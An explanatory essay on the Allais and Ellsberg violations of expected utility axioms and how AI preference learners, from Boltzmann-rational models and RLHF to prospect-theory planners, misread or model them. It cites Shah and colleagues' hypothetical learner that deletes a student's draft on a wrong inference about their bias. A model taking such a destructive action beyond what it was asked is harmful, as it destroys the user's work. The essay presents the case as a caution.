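# Whether AI systems that learn human preferences should correct violations of expected utility axioms

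## What are the expected utility axioms, and how do people violate them?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational person chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The person assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, weights each utility by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the largest total. Economists use the theory to describe behaviour and to give advice, and many designs for artificial agents use it too. The theory rests on a few rules about preferences, called axioms. Researchers have known since the early 1950s that many people violate these axioms in some simple choice problems.

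These violations matter for AI because some systems, called preference learners, infer what a person wants from choices, ratings, corrections or conversation, usually so that they can later advise or act for that person. When the person's choices break an axiom, the learner can copy them, treat them as slips and remove them, or ask the person to reconsider. Which of these is sensible depends partly on what the axioms require and how often people actually break them.

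### Gambles, utility and the axioms

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. A sure payment counts as a gamble too, with a single outcome of probability one. If a gamble pays x with probability p and y with probability q, and so on, its expected utility is

p·u(x) + q·u(y) + …

where u(x) is the utility the person gives to x. The theory has the person prefer whichever gamble scores higher. Utility need not rise in step with money. If a second million adds less utility than the first, the person will turn down some gambles that pay more on average than the sure sum on offer, and this ordinary caution breaks no axiom. The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so one may always set u(0) to 0.

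John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed in 1947 that the theory doesn't need to assume people carry such numbers around. The version of their result in *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) starts only from a person's preferences between gambles. If the person can compare any two gambles, and the preferences are transitive, independent and continuous (a technical condition), then the person behaves exactly as if maximising expected utility for some scale u. The converse also holds. So anyone who accepts the axioms is committed to the theory, and choices that no utility scale can fit must break at least one axiom.

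Four rules do most of the work in what follows.

- Transitivity: if a person prefers p to q and q to r, the person prefers p to r. Someone who would rather have tea than coffee, and coffee than water, should rather have tea than water.
- First-order stochastic dominance: if p gives at least as good a chance as q of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount, the person prefers p. A 60% chance of $100 beats a 50% chance of $100.
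- Independence: if a person prefers p to q, then mixing both with a third gamble in the same proportion does not change the preference. Someone who prefers $30 for sure to an even chance of $70 should also prefer a 50% chance of $30 to a 25% chance of $70.
- The sure-thing principle: events in which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them. In an example from Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, someone who would rather bet on horse A than on horse B should still prefer A when both bets also pay out if horse C wins.

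Few people dispute stochastic dominance, which expected utility implies whenever more money is better. A well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves anyone who violates transitivity with less money. Most of the disagreement is about the last two rules.

The sure-thing principle comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 extended expected utility to cases where nobody has stated the probabilities. It resembles independence but applies to events, such as a horse winning, rather than to probabilities. Mongin warns that the two are not mathematically equivalent and that early writers often conflated them. For gambles with known odds, they constrain choices in the same way if the person treats a two-stage gamble as equal to a single gamble with the same overall chances, a condition that matters in the experiments.

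Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who would buy a certain property if he knew that the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would win, so he buys it without knowing who will win. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, show that this persuasive reasoning supports two separate formal conditions. The first covers cases where learning the event settles exactly what outcome each option has, and most decision theorists find it uncontroversial. The second covers cases where learning the event may still leave an option's outcome uncertain. Later writers gave the name "sure-thing principle" to this second, more contentious condition, which the famous counterexamples violate. A person can therefore accept the businessman's reasoning and still reject the second condition.

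### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in 1952. His version used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs, which experimenters later changed to $1 million and $5 million. Participants make two choices.

In the first choice, option A pays $1 million for certain, while option B gives a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million, and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second choice, option C gives an 11% chance of $1 million and option D gives a 10% chance of $5 million. Both otherwise pay nothing.

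Many people choose A in the first problem and D in the second. In the first, even a 1% chance of getting nothing seems too great a risk when they could have a million for certain. In the second, they will probably get nothing either way, so they may as well try for the larger prize.

No utility scale allows both choices. With u(0) set to 0, the expected utility of A is u(1M), and that of B is 0.10u(5M) + 0.89u(1M). Subtracting the second from the first gives

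A minus B = 0.11u(1M) − 0.10u(5M).

The expected utility of C is 0.11u(1M), and that of D is 0.10u(5M), so

C minus D = 0.11u(1M) − 0.10u(5M).

The two differences are equal. If they are positive, the person should take A and C, and if they are negative, B and D. They are positive if $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to the person as $1 million, and negative if it is worth more. Under the theory, a choice of A therefore implies a lot about the person's other preferences. For example, someone who takes A for this reason should also prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, since 0.9 times 1.1 is less than one.

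Pawitan and Lee lay the options out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, which makes the clash with the sure-thing principle visible.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| C | $1M | $1M | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5M | $0 |

In the last column, A pays the same as B, and C pays the same as D. Without that column, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. Under the sure-thing principle, people should ignore the column, but those who pick A and D evidently do not. Picking A and D also violates independence. If L is a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11, both problems offer an 11% chance of receiving either $1 million or L, and they differ only in what happens the other 89% of the time.

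Allais gave a second example, now called the common ratio effect, in which all the winning probabilities shrink by the same factor. In a standard version, people choose first between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. The probabilities in the second choice are those in the first divided by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. Many people instead take the sure $3,000 in the first and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. The term "Allais pattern" covers both of his examples. People choose the safe option when it is certain, but the risky one when an outcome common to both options changes or all the winning probabilities are scaled down.

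Textbooks usually present this as a discovery about how people behave. Mongin argues from the records of a 1952 conference in Paris that Allais was making a stronger claim about rationality, that very prudent people could make these choices with good reason. Savage, who attended the same conference, at first chose A and D, then switched from D to C and wrote that he had "corrected an error". On the next problem, according to its inventor, Savage kept making choices that violated his own principle.

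### Ellsberg's urn

In the Allais problem the person knows every probability, but in 1961 Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described problems in which some probabilities are unknown. In one, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random, and each bet pays $100 or nothing.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
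|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People usually prefer I to II, and IV to III. In each case they choose the bet with known odds, which has 30 winning balls in the first pair and 60 in the second.

Suppose the person assigns black a probability b. Red has probability 1/3, so preferring I to II implies that b is less than 1/3. Bet IV wins on black or yellow, with probability 2/3, and bet III wins on anything except black, with probability 1 − b. Preferring IV to III therefore implies that 2/3 is greater than 1 − b, which makes b greater than 1/3, so no value of b fits both preferences. This argument doesn't depend on the person's utility function, because only two payoffs occur and everyone prefers $100 to nothing. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two bets in each pair pay the same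 on yellow.

Ellsberg's other problem uses two urns, one with exactly 50 red and 50 black balls and one with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they prefer to draw from the known urn. If these choices reflected their probabilities, red and black in the unknown urn would each have a probability below one half, which is impossible because the two must add up to one. Letting people first draw a small sample from the unknown urn, such as one red ball and one black, made them a little less reluctant to bet on it but did not much change the pattern.

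Ellsberg proposed that people respond to the quality of their information as well as to the likelihoods it suggests. He called information ambiguous when it is scanty, unreliable or conflicting. Ambiguity aversion is the preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones. A learner that assumes expected utility cannot find utilities that fit the Allais choices, even though it has the probabilities. It also cannot find probabilities that fit the Ellsberg choices, where the utilities are trivial.

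### How common the violations are

Ellsberg collected answers informally, largely from people who came to his seminars, and gave no percentages. Later experiments have mostly confirmed ambiguity aversion when people stand to gain and the chance of winning is moderate. When they face losses, or when the event they are betting on is unlikely, many people prefer the unknown odds.

The evidence on the Allais problem is more extensive and more mixed. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) re-examined data from 81 experiments and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reports that 38 of the 81 designs show the paradox, 27 show no systematic pattern, and 16 show the reverse, with more people choosing B and C than A and D.

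Individual studies show how much experimental design matters. Conlisk (1989) gave students the same gambles either as plain probabilities or broken into three steps. Huck and Müller (2012) varied the stakes for both a representative Dutch sample and students in a laboratory. Baillon and colleagues (2016) changed the probabilities so that the risky option moved roughly equal chances to the top prize and to nothing. The figures below come from data that Blavatskyy and colleagues assembled.

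| Experiment | Top prize (2010 US dollars) | Consistent with expected utility | A and D | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, plain probabilities | 8.8 million, hypothetical | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, three steps | 8.8 million, hypothetical | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 5.7 million, hypothetical | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, Dutch public | 28, real | 74% | 19% | 7% |
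| Huck and Müller, students | 28, real | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Baillon and colleagues, one of four versions | 23, real | 41% | 3% | 56% |

A person who tossed a coin for each answer would choose consistently half the time, so 50% in the consistent-choices column is not evidence that people obey the axioms. The evidence against coin-tossing in Conlisk's first row is that one inconsistent pattern was much more common than the other, at 44% against 7%.

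Across all the data, showing the options as plain probabilities rather than in steps or as frequencies was associated with a rise of about 13 percentage points in the Allais pattern. Placing the middle prize close to the top prize and raising the stakes also made the pattern more common. Hypothetical payoffs were associated with a rise of about 10 percentage points, though this estimate is less certain after allowing for likely similarities between experiments by the same team. The even split of probabilities in the last row of the table is associated with the reverse pattern. Allais's own probabilities are split very unevenly, and his second problem has people compare an 11% chance with a 10% chance. These look nearly alike, which may partly explain why people tend to choose the larger prize in that problem.

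The common ratio effect looks more robust. Blavatskyy and colleagues found it in 85 of 143 designs, no effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. But these counts depend on the test. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues had 900 people put values on the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic preference of this kind. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) argues in reply that valuations are themselves a biased test under standard assumptions about random error. It proposes counting the effect only where most people take the safe option in the first choice and most take the risky one in the second. By that stricter standard, 41% of the 143 experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show the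 reverse. The same test gave 10% for the effect and 10% for the reverse when applied to the choices McGranaghan's team had collected.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute the low figure partly to the choice of payoffs and probabilities, since earlier experimenters had mostly used values for which the effect is strong. A wider survey by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, found regularities across payoffs and probabilities that no prominent theory explains, including the leading alternatives to expected utility. This suggests that the violations are real and that no single rate describes them. A system that learned people's risk preferences only from questions in the classic format would record far more of the Allais pattern than one that presented the same gambles in steps.

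### What a preference learner should aim at

The learning target is what a preference learner is meant to recover from a person's behaviour. The example of a user who picked A over B and D over C shows how the three main candidates differ.

If the learner aims to capture choices as the user made them, it looks for a model that reproduces both answers, and a system acting on that model would choose A and D on the user's behalf. Although this system doesn't second-guess the user, somebody still has to decide which answers count, because Conlisk's results suggest that the same person might have answered differently if the gambles had been presented in three steps.

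A second target is what the user would have chosen without slips of attention or arithmetic. A choice is improvable if someone with the same information, the user's own aims and perfect calculation would choose differently. The axioms alone cannot show which choices are improvable. They imply that A and D are inconsistent, but as Pawitan and Lee point out about Savage's change of mind, the sure-thing principle gives no more reason to give up D than to give up A. The learner needs further evidence of error. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, compared three methods for finding such evidence in risky choices and found that they identify different choices as improvable.

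Finally, the learner could aim for the choices that the user endorses after reflection. It would show the user the conflict, perhaps with the ticket table and the arguments on each side, and record what the user then wants, much as researchers do in reflection experiments. This target agrees with the second if the user looks at the table and sees a mistake, but differs from it if the user understands the principle and still declines to follow it, as Allais thought a prudent person might.

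The choice of target matters much more for a system that acts on a learned model than for a single questionnaire, because the system applies the model's treatment of risk to every decision it makes. Suppose the learner assumes expected utility, treats the choice of A as accurate and dismisses the choice of D as noise. It will then estimate that $5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much to this user as $1 million, and the system will choose a 10% chance of $1 million over a 9% chance of $5 million in any similar decision. The user, who chose the larger prize at longer odds when asked, might well object. Yet the same estimate will continue to affect how the system invests the user's savings or picks an insurance policy, including in situations that the user has never faced and would have no particular reason to check.

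## What does a learner that assumes expected utility conclude from Allais choices?

No utilities fit the usual answers to the Allais problems, so a preference learner that assumes expected utility normally treats the mismatch as random error. It then infers that people are indifferent between the options, or that they choose almost at random, even though most have a clear preference in each problem.

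### How comparisons become utilities

Most preference learners start from comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one. The learner assumes a formula that connects the person's hidden utilities to the choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(U(A) − U(B))))

Here U(A) and U(B) are the total utilities of the options and b is a noise parameter. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and AI researchers usually call it a Boltzmann-rational model, which extends to any number of options. In this model, a person picks better options more often and makes more errors when the options are close in value. The person picks A 50% of the time if b times U(A) − U(B) is 0, 73% if it is 1, and 95% if it is 3. The person chooses at random when b is 0 and nearly always takes the better option when b is large.

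The learner infers utilities from the observed choices by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that would have made those choices most probable. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee on seven days out of ten. If the chance of picking tea is s, the probability of that record is proportional to s⁷(1 − s)³, which is largest at s = 0.7. The formula gives 0.7 when b times the utility gap is about 0.85. The record determines only this product, since a large gap with a lot of noise would look the same as a small gap with little noise. To separate the gap from the noise, the learner needs a fixed scale for utility and more choices.

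Chatbot developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers use maximum likelihood to fit a reward model, which serves as the utility function, to these comparisons. They then train the language model to raise its expected reward, with a penalty for changing too much from its starting version.

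Inverse reinforcement learning applies the idea to sequences of actions. The learner watches someone drive or find a way through a building, and looks for the rewards that would make those actions sensible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual version, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q). Q is the immediate reward plus the expected future reward if the person acts as well as possible from then on. To compute that expectation, the learner multiplies the value of each possible next situation by its probability and adds up the results, so it assumes expected utility at every step.

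A learner can draw the wrong conclusion even when no single choice looks odd. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated worlds, an agent moving on a grid may slip sideways at any step, and an agent that overestimates this risk makes a long detour around some penalty squares. A learner that assumed the agent knew the odds would infer that the agent cares more about the penalties than it does.

### The Allais calculation

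In the Allais problems, let u(0) = 0, u($5 million) = 1 and u($1 million) = v, where the learner has to find v. The utility gap between the safe and the risky option is then 0.11v − 0.10 in both problems. The formula therefore gives the same probability s of a safe choice in both, whatever v and b are.

Suppose 100 people answer both problems, and 80 take the safe option A in the first but only 20 take the safer option C in the second. The probability of this record is proportional to

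s⁸⁰(1 − s)²⁰ × s²⁰(1 − s)⁸⁰ = s¹⁰⁰(1 − s)¹⁰⁰

which is largest at s = 0.5. The best-fitting model predicts an even split in both problems, although the real split was four to one each time, in opposite directions. More generally, when equal numbers answer each problem, the best fit is the average of the two shares. If 80% had chosen A and 40% had chosen C, the learner would have reported a mild preference for safety in both problems.

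The formula gives 50% only if b(0.11v − 0.10) is zero, which means that either v is 10/11, about 0.91, or b is zero. The learner's conclusion depends on what other choices it has seen. If the same people choose carefully elsewhere, for instance by nearly always taking a 60% chance of $100 over a 50% chance, b must be well above zero and v ends up near 0.91. A system acting on that value would be indifferent between A and B, so adding a dollar to B's prizes would be enough to make it swap a user's certain million for B. If choices between other gambles imply that v is, say, 0.5, the learner will instead lower b. It will then treat these people as erratic and give less weight to everything else they choose.

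More data would not help, because a million answers in the same proportions would only make the learner more confident in the same even split. Giving each person a separate v and b would not help either, because each person would still choose A and C with equal probability, so the shares of the whole group choosing A and C would have to be equal too.

The common ratio effect differs because dividing all the winning probabilities by four also divides the utility gap by four, which gives noise more influence on the second choice. If 80% take the sure $3,000 in the first choice, the formula predicts that about 59% will take the safer gamble in the second. An expected utility maximiser who makes random errors can therefore produce a weak common ratio effect, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid also point out, but the predicted share choosing the safer gamble never falls below half. A result that passes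 their stricter test, which requires the majority to switch sides, is therefore harder to explain as noise.

Keeping risky choices out of the data can discard a lot of information about what people value. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an official who decides whether to quarantine travellers. Decisions about travellers with symptoms and no test reveal something about the official's values, while releasing a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test reveals nothing, because anyone would do it. An official who minimises expected loss will quarantine anyone whose probability of being ill exceeds some threshold, which depends on how the official weighs public health against personal freedom. Laidlaw and Russell proved that enough decisions of this kind identify the trade-off to any desired precision. The proof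 extends to some people who fall short of the best decision rule, such as those who ignore part of the evidence. But an official who overweights small probabilities would start quarantining at a lower risk than their values alone would justify, and the method would wrongly infer a greater fear of the disease.

### Building the violation into the model

The main alternative is to change the assumed planner, the possibly flawed procedure by which a person turns values into choices. Models with probability weighting assume that people respond to a transformed version of the probabilities. In the rank-dependent form, the learner sorts the outcomes from best to worst and applies a weighting function w to the chance of getting each outcome or something better. The weight of an outcome is the amount by which w rises when that outcome is added. For option B this gives

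V(B) = w(0.10)·u(5M) + [w(0.99) − w(0.10)]·u(1M).

Cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, uses the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

for gains. If γ is 1, the weights are simply the probabilities. With γ at 0.61, a commonly used value, w(0.10) is 0.186, w(0.11) is 0.195 and w(0.99) is 0.912. Raising the chance of winning from 10% to 11% adds only 0.009 to the weight, while raising it from 99% to certainty adds 0.088, about ten times as much. The two gaps are now different:

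A minus B = 0.275v − 0.186

C minus D = 0.195v − 0.186

For any v between about 0.68 and 0.95, the safe option has the higher value in the first problem and the lower value in the second, which is the Allais pattern. With v at 0.79 and b at 44, the choice formula gives 80% safe choices in the first problem and 20% in the second, as in the example.

The exact fit is unimpressive because the learner can adjust two numbers, v and b, to match only two shares. Setting γ to 0.8 fits equally well and gives a v of 0.88. The learner would need choices from many other gambles to decide between these versions, and it might find that none fits, since McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues found regularities in risky choices that no prominent theory explains.

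Even with a good fit, the designer has to decide what the system should do with the weights. The system can keep them, which treats the extra importance of certainty as part of what the user values. Or it can use them only to explain the choices, and apply the learned utilities to the true probabilities.

| Model | Learned v | Predicted safe choices | What the system would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
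| Expected utility with noise | 0.91, or b = 0 | 50% and 50% | Indifferent in both problems |
| Rank-dependent, weights kept | 0.79 | 80% and 20% | A and D |
| Rank-dependent, weights removed | 0.79 | 80% and 20% | B and D |

In the last row, the utility gap at the true probabilities is 0.11 × 0.79 − 0.10, or about −0.013, so the riskier option has higher expected utility in both problems. The system would overrule the 80% who chose A, the certain million, and leave the popular choice of D alone. A learner that treated the choice of A as accurate and D as noise would correct D instead. The designer's model of error thus determines which choice the system corrects, and behaviour alone may not be enough to show whether that model is right.

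### Prediction and adoption in working systems

Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, which Majumdar and colleagues proposed in 2017, estimates a person's attitude to risk along with the rewards. It replaces the average over outcomes with a more cautious score. A simple example adds half of the ordinary expected utility to half of the average utility over the worst 50% of outcomes. In the first Allais problem, the worst half of B includes the 1% chance of nothing, which lowers B's score. In the second problem, the worst half of both options is nothing, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This score gives the Allais pattern for any v between about 0.77 and 0.91, so the method can predict the violation. Whether the system also violates expected utility in its own choices depends on how the designer uses the result. A system built to imitate the person would keep the caution, but Shah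 and colleagues list risk sensitivity among the biases that a learner should account for, which implies acting on the rewards without it.

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses cumulative prospect theory to help robots predict the choices of people they work with. The paper points out that when someone reliably prefers the option with the lower expected reward, a Boltzmann-rational model can do no better than a uniform guess. This is the same failure as in the Allais calculation. In one experiment, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. A stable tower always earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. The ten participants in the laboratory built the stable tower in 75% of trials. With the Boltzmann-rational model, the robot expected them to build the unstable tower and often reached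 for the cup they wanted. With the prospect theory model, participants finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

This robot uses the weights only to predict the person's next move. It doesn't adopt the person's caution, and its own aim is still to finish the tower efficiently. The results also don't show that anyone violated an axiom. Choosing a certain 20 points over a gamble that averages 21 is ordinary caution, which a slightly curved utility function would explain. The Boltzmann-rational model did badly here partly because Kwon and colleagues had it treat points as utility.

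Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a training method for language models that Ethayarajh and colleagues developed from prospect theory's value function. This function measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and usually gives losses more weight than equal gains, a tendency known as loss aversion. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. KTO needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable. It treats an answer as a gain or a loss according to how much more likely the model has become to produce it since training began, compared with the average change. Training then adjusts the model to maximise the resulting value.

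KTO therefore adopts part of prospect theory as its goal but omits probability weighting, the part that matters for Allais. Ethayarajh and colleagues left it out because users see single answers and never the full range of answers that a model might give. Without probability weights, and with the reference point fixed, the value function is a utility scale, so it cannot produce the Allais pattern. By default, KTO also omits loss aversion by weighting desirable and undesirable answers equally. In 2024, replacing a leading alternative with KTO raised one model's score on a mathematics test from 40.0 to 53.5, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make models more factual. These gains are in answer quality and do not show whether a model would handle a user's money with the caution the user would want.

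All these methods require someone to choose the right kind of error in advance, and a wrong choice can do harm. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who allows a month for a paper that should take two weeks, but still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributed the delay to short-term temptation might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. To avoid such assumptions, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the planning of simulated agents with various biases. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network's inaccuracies as a planner reduced performance by much more than the gain.

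### Do language models predict people's risky choices?

A language model that advises a user about savings learns what to expect of people from its training, not from an explicit formula for choice. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested the leading models of the time on 9,831 gambling problems with recorded human choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting a participant's choice, its predictions correlated 0.94 with a rule that always picks the higher average payout. People's choices correlated only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.61 with people's choices, and came closer to them when the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead.

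This comparison uses expected monetary value as its rule, so part of the difference reflects ordinary risk aversion, which violates no expected utility axiom. Still, a model based on the assumption that people maximise their average winnings will produce wrong inferences about risk-averse users as well as those who follow the Allais pattern.

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, which is closer to what a preference learner does. The models saw pairs of choices between sets of sweets and judged which choice showed a stronger liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices had a 0.97 correlation with people's ranking. Psychologists had already found that people interpret one another's choices as if everyone chose rationally, even though they don't choose that way themselves. The error is therefore hard to notice, because a person checking the model's reading of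 a user will tend to make the same assumption.

Later work shows that training on human choices can remove much of the problem, so the overly rational predictions look like a default. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on the share of people who chose each option in about 13,000 problems. On 1,462 new problems, its predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points. GPT-4o was off by about 40 points in the 2024 tests, though its predictions were all-or-nothing, which inflates the error. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with those of a simulated expected-value maximiser, the model's written reasoning shifted to comparing expected values.

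It is less clear how well such training carries over. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, found that a version of GPT-4o trained on human choices best predicted choices between gambles described in words, picking the majority's choice 87% of the time. For gambles with stated numbers, a model that combined machine learning with psychological theory still did better. A model may also predict correctly for a shallow reason. In the St. Petersburg game, whose average payout is infinite, people will pay only a small amount to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 models on this game and cautions that a model may give a similarly low bid just because sensible answers to such questions are usually small numbers.

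Models without special training do not always err towards expected value. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini simulated the lottery choices of survey participants and were more risk-averse than the participants themselves. Recent models also tend to understate how much people vary. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave language models the choices that job applicants had faced between a standard job and a more flexible one at different wages. As the wage gap widened, the applicants shifted gradually from one job to the other, while the language models switched abruptly, as if b in the choice formula were too high and everyone had the same tastes. Models built to output a probability for each option followed the gradual shift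 more closely. Only one of the study's tasks, a game of opening boxes when one hides a bomb, was mainly about risk.

The evidence is mixed on how models choose for themselves, which is a separate question from how they predict people's choices. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that reasoning models chose almost exactly as an expected-payoff maximiser would, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports the same default behaviour. However, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers to preference questions became more human-like as the models became larger or more advanced.

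Information about how people choose can also change a model's own choices. A designer who uses a rank-dependent formula can use the probability weights to predict choices and leave them out of the goal, but a language model has no such built-in separation. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen 2.5, about an experiment in which people had accepted or rejected bets on a coin toss, then asked which bets the models would accept. The models became more loss-averse if the people in the story had been loss-averse. They also became more loss-averse after reading summaries of scientific papers that described loss aversion as a bias, and the increase was larger when the paper reported a stronger effect. The prompt in the test with summaries told the models to answer using only the text provided, which may have encouraged them to copy it.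 Both models are also old by now. But an assistant that keeps notes on how its user handles losses, and uses them when picking investments, is in much the same position.

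## Can behaviour alone show whether a violation is an error or a value?

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the Allais pattern is a mistake or part of what a person values. A person's choices depend on what they want and how they turn those wants into choices, but a learner observes only the choices. It can explain any surprising choice by changing its estimate of either one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this holds for every possible pattern of behaviour, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. A designer therefore has to add assumptions, which determine whether the learner treats the violation as an error.

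### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the person wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. If the person's actual policy is π, a pair (p, R) fits the evidence whenever p(R) = π.

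Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Any set of preferences is therefore compatible with any behaviour. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

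A system that doesn't know which reward function is right can serve the person badly. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, its shortfall under some reward function that fits the evidence is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

Three pairs are especially easy to construct, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. For a user who chooses A over B and D over C in the Allais problems, the pairs are as follows.

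| The user is | Reward function | Planner | A system acting on the reward would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward | A and D |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward | B and C |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows a fixed policy | Anything |

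The reversal in the middle row works for any planner and reward function. If the two together fit the behaviour, so does the opposite reward function paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and infer from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites in this situation.

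Economics has a construction similar to the fully rational pair. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, in Boltzmann-type models, setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its observed probability always reproduces the behaviour perfectly. If 80% of people choose A over B, this method gives A a reward of log 0.8 and B a reward of log 0.2. These rewards contain no information about how much anyone values money.

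Researchers had long known of milder ambiguities that affect even a perfectly rational person, such as the arbitrary zero point and unit of the utility scale. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains another. The learner can add a bonus for entering a situation and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when the person leaves, without changing the best course of action. Observing the person in two environments that work differently enough can remove this ambiguity, leaving only an unknown constant. The planner ambiguity remains, because a new environment only adds entries to a policy that the theorem assumes the learner already knows.

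### Why the simplest explanation is not the intended one

Infinitely many theories also fit any set of scientific data, and scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether a learner could do the same. They measured the complexity of a planner and reward function by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Running the planner on the reward function always yields the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only a few lines of code beyond the policy, so it is close to the minimum complexity. The intended pair, which matches human judgements about what counts as a mistake, has to include more information. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate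 than for wine. The intended pair would have to specify how much of each person's price for chocolate came from the digits and how much from liking chocolate, while a degenerate pair only has to record the price.

A learner that searched for the simplest fit would therefore tend to settle on a degenerate pair. It also couldn't use simplicity to tell the intended pair from its reversal, since they differ by little more than two minus signs.

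These steps are not equally secure. The claim about degenerate pairs assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single character stands for the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is more complex, citing disagreements about rationality and the long failure to find a simple theory of it. A compact theory of human error might still be found, but its reversal would be about as compact. Changing the measure of complexity doesn't solve the problem either. Counting running time makes little difference, because programs for degenerate pairs can also run quickly. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three pairs in the table but admit others that spread the policy across both parts.

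People nevertheless interpret one another's behaviour, and often agree. Nobody thinks that a man who walks into a glass door wanted to hit it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. Such assumptions work well in cases like the glass door but are less useful for the Allais problems, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite as a case where people disagree about which answer is rational.

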